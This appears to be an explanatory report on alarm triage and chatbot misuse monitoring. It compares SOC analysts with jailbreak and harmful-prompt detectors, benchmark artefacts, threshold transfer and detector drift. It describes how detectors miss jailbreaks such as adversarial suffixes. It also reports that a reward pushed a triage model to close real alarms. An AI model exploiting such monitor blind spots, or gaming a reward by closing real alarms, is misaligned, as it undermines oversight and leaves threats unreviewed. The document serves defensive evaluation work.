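Interviews record what analysts think of their work, but not how well they do it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 analysts at one European centre on six alarms from their own workplace, two genuine and four false. The analysts had their normal tools and 30 minutes for all six, and gave a verdict and a written reason for each.

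The analysts were right in 60 of 72 verdicts, or 83%, but only 31% of the answers had both a correct verdict and a correct explanation. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had caused the alarm. Eleven analysts recognised the alarm as false, but only one could explain why. Some analysts confirmed that they went by whether the activity felt normal. That feeling may often be accurate, but a colleague cannot check it, and an engineer cannot use it to improve the rule.

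On the two real threats, the analysts gave the right verdict 19 times out of 24, so about a fifth of the answers were wrong or missing. Analysts could do worse in ordinary work, because a third of the alarms in the test were real and nobody had to read hundreds of false ones first. They could also do better, because they may have more than five minutes for a difficult case. The answers the paper counts as correct are also open to some doubt, because it lists a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm but a footnote calls it a true one.

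Participants with more experience or confidence did not reliably give better explanations. One participant finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but had not looked at the detailed fields of the alarms. Others complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of machines, and they had not found it in the time available.

### The semantic gap

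Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a detector reports and what its operator needs to know. An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but an analyst has to decide whether it is an attack, because being unusual is not a reason to disconnect a machine or ban a customer.

Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues about unusual traffic that only facts from outside the network could explain. One team saw a flood of unfamiliar traffic, which came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Another was puzzled by a customer with no traffic on Fridays, until someone thought of the working week in places such as Dubai. Signature systems can also leave analysts without an explanation if the vendor keeps its rules secret. One interviewee had little respect for alarms from a product that gave no reason for them.

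An alarm about a chatbot conversation might give only the conversation's number and a distance score of 0.93, against a threshold of 0.90. The reviewer then has to read the whole session, which may run to thousands of words, without knowing what to look for. If nothing seems wrong, the reviewer can't tell whether the monitor made a mistake or they missed the harmful part.

The second version quotes message 14, in which the user asks how to disable a hospital's backups before encrypting its files. It cites the rule against ransomware that the request appears to break, and shows that the account is three days old and already has a warning for seeking stolen passwords. The reviewer can check the quotation in a minute, read the messages around it, and reject the alarm for a specific reason, such as the passage being part of an exercise for hospital staff.

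A monitor's design limits how much of this evidence it can provide. A monitor that measures closeness to known attacks can show the stored attack that matched. One that scores passages separately can point to the passage that scored highest. One that measures distance from harmless use offers less, because the nearest ordinary conversation rarely explains what is wrong with the flagged one. A text monitor can write out a reason, but the reason may not be what produced its verdict, and a fluent explanation may discourage reviewers from checking. Some of the analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested copied the alarm's name or the tool's output as their own explanation. A quotation is safer than a summary because the reviewer can compare it with the original.

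### Fewer and better alarms

Many alarms have the same cause, so it makes sense to deal with that cause once, as Klaus Julisch argued in 2003 in *Clustering Intrusion Detection Alarms to Support Root Cause Analysis*. He observed that a few dozen persistent causes generally account for over 90% of the alarms an IDS raises. His method groups similar alarms so that an analyst can work out what causes each large group. Someone can then fix the cause or filter out its alarms. The furniture shop's sales would form one such group. On a chatbot, hundreds of alarms from students pasting in the same exercise from a security course might form another.

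Operators can also tune the rules by adding exceptions for activity they know to be harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. One set of rules raised 4,310 false positives a day. Tuning suppressed rules for the users and machines that had set them off during harmless activity, which reduced the false positives to 62 a day. The share of attacks detected fell only from 69% to 60%.

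That small loss understates the risk. The tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of the types that existed when they were tuned, but only 22% of attacks of ten types that Canale wrote later. Exceptions also stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. An exception for a furniture shop, for example, makes sense only while the shop sells drop tables. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

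A third method is to rank alarms so that analysts read the most promising ones first. Canale gives less weight to rules that fire often:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's original score and f is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A signal with a score of 0.8 keeps a weight of about 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.1 if it fires 70 times. A system with this weighting and a plainer version both detected 62% of attacks. The weighted system raised 30 false positives a day, compared with 290 for the plainer version.

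Ranking helps analysts use their limited time well, but it doesn't give them more time. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better systems found within a budget of ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack was ranked against ten times as much harmless activity. A chatbot's reviewers would face the same problem if the chatbot gained users but no more reviewers.

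### Can a language model read the alarms?

Language models don't get tired, so they are an obvious choice to read alarms first. Canale gave two of Google's models each alarm, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the users and machines involved. If the model answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alarm without showing it to an analyst.

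| | Before triage | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Look-alikes among them | 16.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Attacks still flagged, out of 73 | 39 | 22 | 27 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives. Harmless activities that resemble attacks, such as emergency repairs or nightly backups, made up half of the false positives before triage and about three quarters or more of those that remained. The analysts' queue becomes much shorter, but the average alarm in it is probably harder to judge.

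The models also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, which removed those attacks from the queue. Neither model cited an event that was absent from the material it had received, so invented evidence does not explain these closures. Context about users and machines helped flash-lite, which kept 30% of all attacks in the queue with it and 21% without it, with the same number of false positives.

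Canale also trained a smaller model for the job, and the reward used in one stage of training shows how a triage system can learn to close too much. Leaving out some smaller terms, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real one. Sending an alarm to a person earned half a point if it was real and nothing if it was false. If an alarm has probability p of being real, closing it earns (1 − p) − p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

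1 − 2p > 0.5p

which means whenever p is below 0.4. Before this stage, the model wrongly closed 36% of alarms about types of attack it had not seen in training. In six training runs with the reward, that share rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale treats the incentive as a likely explanation and not an established one. But on a real service, where perhaps one alarm in a hundred is genuine, such a reward would favour closing almost everything. A centre that counts closed tickets gives its human analysts a similar incentive.

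The most effective remedy was to limit what the model could decide. In the full system, fixed rules sent the most serious alarms straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only with a confidence of at least 0.9. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 removed none of the other 25 from the queue, and it reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But in three new simulations, it removed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

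These simulations contained far more attacks than a real service would. In the first test, 57% of the alarms were real before the model filtered them. As a rough illustration, suppose Gemini 4's results from that test held for the invented chatbot. Its 10,090 daily alarms would shrink to about 1,060, which would need 11 reviewers instead of 105. About 28 of the 90 real alarms would be among the roughly 9,000 that the model closed. A reviewer who checked 100 randomly chosen closed alarms a day would find a real one about every three days. Automated triage would therefore save a great deal of reading, but much of the remaining difficulty would be in judging the look-alikes and finding the real alarms that the model had wrongly closed.

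### Reading other people's conversations

A person who reviews chatbot conversations has much the same job as a SOC analyst, but fewer chances to ask questions. When a customer's server goes quiet, the analyst can call the customer to ask whether something has changed. A reviewer usually has to decide from the text alone whether a violent scene belongs to a novel. Account history would help, but reading it intrudes further on someone who has probably done nothing wrong. Each false alarm that reaches a reviewer already means a stranger has read an innocent person's conversation.

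According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said that its system flags conversations in which someone appears to be planning to harm others. Human reviewers then read them and can report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people also discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, so the topic alone is not enough to act on.

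In June 2025, the system flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, explains that reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to the authorities, in February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

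The detector had therefore raised the alarm eight months earlier, and the dispute is about what people did with it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints from people present at the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that department took part or that public relations played any role. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

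After the ban, the user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. The company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

OpenAI now says that it would call the police in such a case, but knowing how this case ended isn't enough to judge the old rule. We would also need to know how many similar accounts the reviewers saw and how many of those users never hurt anyone. Mistaken referrals can do harm. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims, cites OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Frequent referrals would also send the police mostly false alarms, just as nervous analysts do with their customers. Still, the possible benefit is so large that referrals could be justified even if most were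 mistaken.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider a referral, and that experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The looser criteria should catch more real threats and produce more mistaken referrals, as a lower threshold does in a detector. The decisions are hard in a different way from a SOC analyst's routine work. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that staff may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

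OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026). By comparison, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year. The two kinds of report involve different decisions. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whatever the user intends, while referring a threat of violence requires a judgement about what someone will do. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police (Fortune, 2026), which would leave less of that judgement to the companies.

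Referrals can also lose context. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without the replies.

OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that the company has not disclosed how many referrals concerned specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. To judge its reviewers, outsiders would need to know how many flagged conversations the reviewers read for each referral and how many referrals the police found justified.

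## Why do good test scores fail to carry over to real traffic?

Operators rely largely on test scores to choose monitors and estimate how many reviewers they will need. A monitor that does very well in a test often does much worse in use, because the test data differ from real traffic in ways that make attacks easier to recognise. Intrusion detection researchers encountered this problem with their first large public test.

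### A simulated air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and added attacks. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes the second round, in which eight organisations entered 18 systems. The organisations had three weeks of traffic for development, and the laboratory tested their systems on another two weeks, which contained 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of them new. With at most ten false alarms a day, the top four systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

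The laboratory's own account, *Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000), calls such evaluations essential for research. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh acknowledged that he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, but he found many faults in it, mostly in the 1998 round. His most important objection was that nobody seemed to have checked whether the simulated traffic caused false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. All the false alarms in the test came from that traffic, so the published rates might be a poor guide to those on a real network.

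The simulation also carried too little traffic. On four days that McHugh examined, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. It apparently left out the harmless "crud" that Paxson found in real traffic. Probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, were by far the most common kind of attack in practice but made up only about a fifth of the attacks in the simulation. In the 1998 test, 85 attacks targeted three machines, so a contestant could have avoided many false alarms by ignoring the other machines on the base. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

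He also did not show that any of these faults had changed the results. He asked whether they mattered and answered, "Perhaps and perhaps not."

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan showed that some of them mattered a great deal. They built a detector "that could not possibly work", which checks a single byte in each packet that opens a connection from outside. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and afterwards it raises an alarm for any new value. The version that caught the most attacks used the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in two weeks, which would have put it among the best entries in 1999.

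It succeeded because of a data artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data were produced rather than from what they are meant to represent. A public web server gets visitors from new addresses all day, so a new address is very weak evidence of an attack. But the simulated harmless traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, half of which appeared in the first 0.1% of that traffic. Many of the attacks came from other addresses, so an unfamiliar address was a strong sign of an attack in the simulation.

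Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 outside addresses in a real university server's traffic, 53% of which appeared only in the second half of the data. When they mixed this traffic into the simulated data for both training and testing, the same detector caught no attacks.

One version of the detector, which read the first number of the address, still caught four attacks with no false alarms. All four were neptune attacks, which forge sender addresses from unused ranges. Those addresses come from the attack itself, so the detector could still spot them when the background traffic changed.

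Another artefact involved a counter that every packet carries and that each router on its path reduces by one. According to KDnuggets (2007), all the malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. Such artefacts had also affected their own earlier work, where three of their more serious detectors caught many attacks through unfamiliar addresses. A researcher who keeps whatever improves the score can therefore exploit an artefact without meaning to.

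### The KDD Cup data

The 1999 KDD Cup, a machine learning competition, used a version of the simulated traffic that turned seven weeks of data into about five million connection records for training (OpenML hosts a copy). Each record describes a connection with 41 features and a label, so researchers could train a classifier without knowing much about networks. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, by Engen, Vincent and Phalp, reports that researchers used the data for nearly a decade, although their published findings disagreed. According to KDnuggets, they kept using it because nothing better was available.

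In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found two flaws that they thought made the data a very poor test of anomaly detectors. One is that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records are redundant. Duplicates can inflate a detector's score. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attack records, 900 of them near-identical records of one flood of traffic and the other 100 all different from each other. A detector that recognises only the flood has a detection rate of 90%, even though it misses every other attack.

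Tavallaee and colleagues proposed a replacement, NSL-KDD, made of selected records from the original. The dataset also lists how many of 21 trained classifiers labelled each record correctly, so researchers can check whether a new detector gets any of the hard ones right. But the records still come from traffic simulating a 1990s air force base, so a detector tuned to NSL-KDD is still tuned to simulated traffic.

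### Holding out whole datasets

Prompt classifiers have much the same problem. Researchers usually train them on a mixture of public collections, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can therefore score well by telling the collections apart, as Reflex-Guard's may have done. The usual test does not reveal this because it uses held-out prompts from the same collections.

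*When Benchmarks Lie* tests for the problem directly, with a method called leave-one-dataset-out. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A probe on a language model's activations learns from all the datasets except one, and the test uses only the dataset left out. The process then repeats for each of the others. Six datasets came with their own test prompts, which makes it possible to compare the two methods:

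| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

(The two accuracy figures for a dataset come from different samples, so the gaps are approximate.)

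For the same probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912, so the chance of a random attack scoring below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from pooling, because the second figure combines scores from many separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But the accuracy figures in the table do not depend on pooling, and most of them also fell sharply.

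The cause of the drop is less certain than its size. A second classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, so the shortcut was available. *When Benchmarks Lie* removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but AUROC barely changed, probably because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, also failed to close the gap.

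It is also hard to predict which datasets a probe will do badly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when each was held out of training, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. On a set of attacks on agents, the probe caught 98.9% when it read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

### Bombs and bread

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such probes learn. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each time using harmless prompts from a collection called Alpaca and harmful prompts from one other collection. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections. But they detected only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench when trained on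 other collections.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in several collections with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to recognise harm should let these sentences through, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When GPT-4o reworded some of the harmless sentences so that they no longer had the typical form of the harmful instructions, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. Alarming vocabulary also caused false positives. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions containing such words, such as how to kill a Python process.

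In another experiment, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, not far below the probes. This suggests that the test was too easy, because both kinds of classifier were tested on prompts from the collections they had trained on, and they could have used different cues to tell the collections apart. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that probes rely on surface patterns, but the bread experiment is better evidence for that because it changes the meaning while holding the form nearly constant.

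When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, all three classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, so the probes' failures don't show that the models lack information about harm. The probes' task was much harder than answering that question, because they had to learn what "harmful" meant from at most 500 prompts from each of two collections. A rule about style would have fit those examples as well as a rule about harm.

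More varied training seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' better probe detected 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench after training on one harmful collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on the same model, trained on sixteen other datasets, detected 90.8% and 42.8%. The two studies differ in other ways, but the improvement on AdvBench is large enough to take seriously. The smaller improvement on HarmBench suggests that variety alone may not be enough.

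### Thresholds that do not transfer

Even a detector that ranks prompts well can raise far too many alarms if the operator sets its threshold on the wrong harmless data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with four chat models, twelve families of jailbreaks and four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, is the trajectory-based detector mentioned earlier. It places each prompt relative to harmful and harmless reference prompts.
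- GradSafe compares the changes that a prompt would cause in the model during training with those from known examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal.
- The last is an ordinary linear probe.

They first set each threshold to allow 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. Because the thresholds were set on so few prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but hardly to 27%. The probe, GradSafe and a simpler text-based filter also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three.

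A threshold based on Dolly was too low for people who wrote differently, because real users' prompts tended to score higher than Dolly's tidy ones. The harmless reference examples for MTK and the probe also included other Dolly prompts, so both had in effect learned that Dolly's style was normal.

Setting the threshold on real prompts largely fixed the false positives, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The linear probe's rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of the earlier success came from a threshold so low that it also flagged a large share of ordinary users.

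Thresholds from one collection of real prompts worked better on another, though not perfectly. A mismatch can also make a monitor flag fewer sessions than expected. The 5% setting in Iris Cyber Probe, for example, flagged far fewer than 5% of ordinary coding sessions. An operator whose traffic is mostly such sessions could lower the threshold and catch more misuse within the same budget.

### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

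Tehabsim and colleagues also tried a stricter budget of 1%, with thresholds set on real prompts. The linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector, at 41.6%. MTK on the same model had the highest average AUROC, at 0.962, but detected only 17.4% of attacks at this budget.

Both figures can be right because AUROC covers all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. Suppose a test has 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and that 40 of the harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the other 960 score lower. An attack then outranks a harmless prompt in 96% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. With a false positive budget of 1%, the detector may flag only ten harmless prompts, so its threshold must be above every attack score and it catches nothing. With a budget of 5%, it may flag 50 harmless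 prompts, so the threshold can be set low enough to catch all 100 attacks.

Something similar happened with SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add an adversarial suffix to the request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA. It detected 11.4% of these prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, and MTK detected 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% false positive budget.

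A detector with a lower AUROC can also catch more attacks at a given false-positive budget. The text-based filter measures how improbable a prompt's wording is to a language model. On Llama-2, its average AUROC was just 0.574, hardly better than chance, because many jailbreaks are fluent. But it caught every SAA prompt, because SAA suffixes make the text very improbable. At the 1% budget, its average detection rate was 17.1%, compared with 12.5% for MTK, which had a higher AUROC.

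An average across families can also mislead. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model missed more than 80% of at least one sizeable family, even though the AUROC for that family was 0.85 or higher.

The choice of reference prompts also mattered. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. Detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement reduced both SAA detection, from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others, from 47.2% to 9.5%. The results on Llama-2 included an artefact much like those in the DARPA data. MTK ranked SAA prompts better when its random sample of harmful references included more of three entries with formatting errors.

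Random choices can make a published result look better than it should. MTK's software comes with one fixed random seed per model, which determines, among other things, which reference prompts it uses. Compared with about 50 other seeds, the supplied one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about the reason, but a single published run is a poor guide to the results another user will get.

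The low detection rates are not a direct measure of harm, because the study counts attack prompts whether or not they work, and many probably do not. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had rated harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on. But the attacks were all published ones, and none was designed to evade these detectors, so an attacker who adapts may do better.

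### Specialised products and general models

The studies so far mostly tested detectors that researchers had built themselves. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five products that companies offer to other businesses and developers. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions that use jailbreak techniques. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to six general language models with a simple instruction to classify each as harmful or benign. Some of the results were:

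| System | Plain harmful prompts detected | Harmful jailbreaks detected | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general model) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

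(The original table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. Its figures match the study's breakdown by type of harm only in the order given here.)

LLM Guard caught four fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request in plain words. It had evidently learned to recognise jailbreak templates rather than the harmful requests inside them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the study, adds that most of the products flagged any question in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These errors don't lower the benchmark's overall score, which counts false positives only on plain prompts.

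NeMo, the best of the products, is a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate instruction. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more for detecting misuse than specialised training does. The comparison is a little unfair to the products, since some are meant to catch only jailbreaks or prompt injection, not plain harmful requests. GPT-4, which came first in the test, also helped to label the prompts. The results date from January and February 2025, so the products and models tested are now old.

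*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and qualified the conclusion. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised system, Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9% and flagged none of the harmless prompts. The best general model detected 93.5%, not significantly less, but took almost four times as long. On jailbreaks, the general models were still ahead. The median specialised system flagged about 50% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, compared with about 14% for the median general model. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

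Waibl and colleagues also found an artefact in their own data. In their first run, a small model made by Mistral did best by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of the harmful prompts. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was responding to the related model's style. After they had another model paraphrase the synthetic prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's rate changed much. Language models now write a large share of training and test data, so this kind of artefact could be common, and it is harder to notice than a counter that is always one too low.

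### Detectors that did transfer

Some detectors work well on data from new sources. Qwen3Guard's result is one of the better examples, because Waibl and colleagues assembled the test independently and wrote many of the prompts by hand. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probe did almost as well on the safeguard dataset when it was held out of training as when it was included. The probe also correctly passed 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of another harmless collection, though it was trained on neither. In the same paper, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

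These successes are mostly on plain requests, whether harmful or harmless. The same Llama Guard caught only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Prompt injection is a partial exception. In *BELLS-O*, a small dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, far ahead of any general model. However, the test used two public collections, which may resemble PIGuard's training data, and the general models had instructions to look for harm, not injections.

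Good results on one set of plain requests don't guarantee good results on another, either. In the 2025 BELLS test, a later version of Llama Guard detected between 43% and 87% of plain harmful requests, depending on the type of harm. This may be partly because the two tests use different definitions of harm. The harmful requests in BELLS included ones for expert advice and help with government decisions, which many people would consider acceptable.

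### What a sound test reports

The operator should measure the false positive rate on recent harmless traffic from the service where the monitor will run, and set the threshold on a separate sample. Sample size also matters. Qwen3Guard's 0% comes from 300 harmless prompts, which by Gao's formula is just enough to show that the rate is below 1%. All 300 were also chosen to be clearly harmless, so the result is little evidence of how often Qwen3Guard would flag harmless prompts from novelists or security teachers.

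The test should give a separate detection rate for each family of attacks at that same threshold. If the detector depends on a random choice of reference prompts, the results should cover several such choices. AUROC is still useful for comparing versions of a detector during development.

The test prompts need to include harmless requests in jailbreak form and harmful requests in plain words, because these cases show whether a detector responds to harm or only to jailbreak templates. At least some attacks should come from sources not used in training. It also helps to run a very crude detector on the same data, such as a word counter or Mahoney and Chan's single-byte detector. If the crude detector does nearly as well as the serious one, the data are probably too easy.

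A useful result might read: "At the threshold in use, the monitor flagged 12 of 20,000 harmless conversations from last month. It caught 81% of role-play jailbreaks and 9% of encoded ones, all from sources not used in training." These figures are invented, but an operator could learn far more from results like these than from an AUROC of 0.96. The tests would still need repeating as traffic changes.

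Providers are well placed to run such tests because they have the traffic. Outside researchers generally do not, for the same privacy reasons that led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate an air force base. Mahoney and Chan compromised by mixing real harmless traffic with artificial attacks, and public collections such as ToxicChat and WildChat allow something similar for conversations. But outsiders cannot run the large providers' own monitors. Mariaccia and colleagues had to leave these monitors, including Anthropic's classifiers, out of BELLS because they had no access to them.

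## How quickly does a monitor go out of date?

Test results lose value over time because attackers invent new methods, ordinary users find new uses for a chatbot, and the company may replace the model that a probe reads. Researchers use "drift" to mean changes in attacks or normal use that make a trained detector less accurate. Drift can be slow. On one dataset, a detector missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A new model can reduce accuracy more than that in a day. One update raised a probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

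### Ten months of jailbreaks

Security companies deal with new attacks largely by sending out new signatures. Old signatures still catch old attacks, so the list grows. A trained classifier has no such list, so its operator has to retrain it and needs to know how often.

*JailbreaksOverTime* measured how quickly such a classifier goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot users. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 used 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates and added a harmful request to each. Half the time they favoured templates with many votes, as a novice might, and the rest of the time they favoured templates that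 were gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained on the first month of data and left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught most of them, but the share it missed was about 27 times as high as at the start.

The figure probably understates how fast a monitor would go out of date against determined attackers. The study covers only single, handwritten messages that could be reused for any harmful request, and it assumes that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. Most of the drift comes from changes in the popularity of 76 templates, so many of the same texts reached the detector repeatedly.

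### Learning from its own labels

Retraining usually requires people to label new examples, which is expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested self-training, in which people labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data, treating its labels as correct, and trained a new detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

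Training a detector on its own labels works only if attacks change slowly enough for the current detector to label most of them correctly. Suppose 100 attack prompts in one week use a new template that resembles an old one, and the detector flags 90 of them. The next version trains on 90 examples with the right label and 10 with the wrong one, so it will probably learn to flag nearly all of them. But if the template is so unfamiliar that the detector flags only 10, the other 90 go into the training data as harmless, and retraining teaches the detector to let the template through.

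The method also did worse with less initial data or a cheaper detector. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Setting | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model trained, one month of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Whole model trained, one week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Smaller model, one month of initial labels | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
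| Classifier on a frozen model, one month of initial labels | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The last row matters most for embedding monitors and activation probes, which also put a small classifier on top of a fixed network. This design had the highest detection rate of all when updated with correct labels, but when updated with its own labels it did slightly worse than with no update. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only once, so a difference of less than a point may be chance. The gap of over four points between its own labels and correct ones is less likely to be chance, and suggests that the operator of such a monitor should budget for some human labelling.

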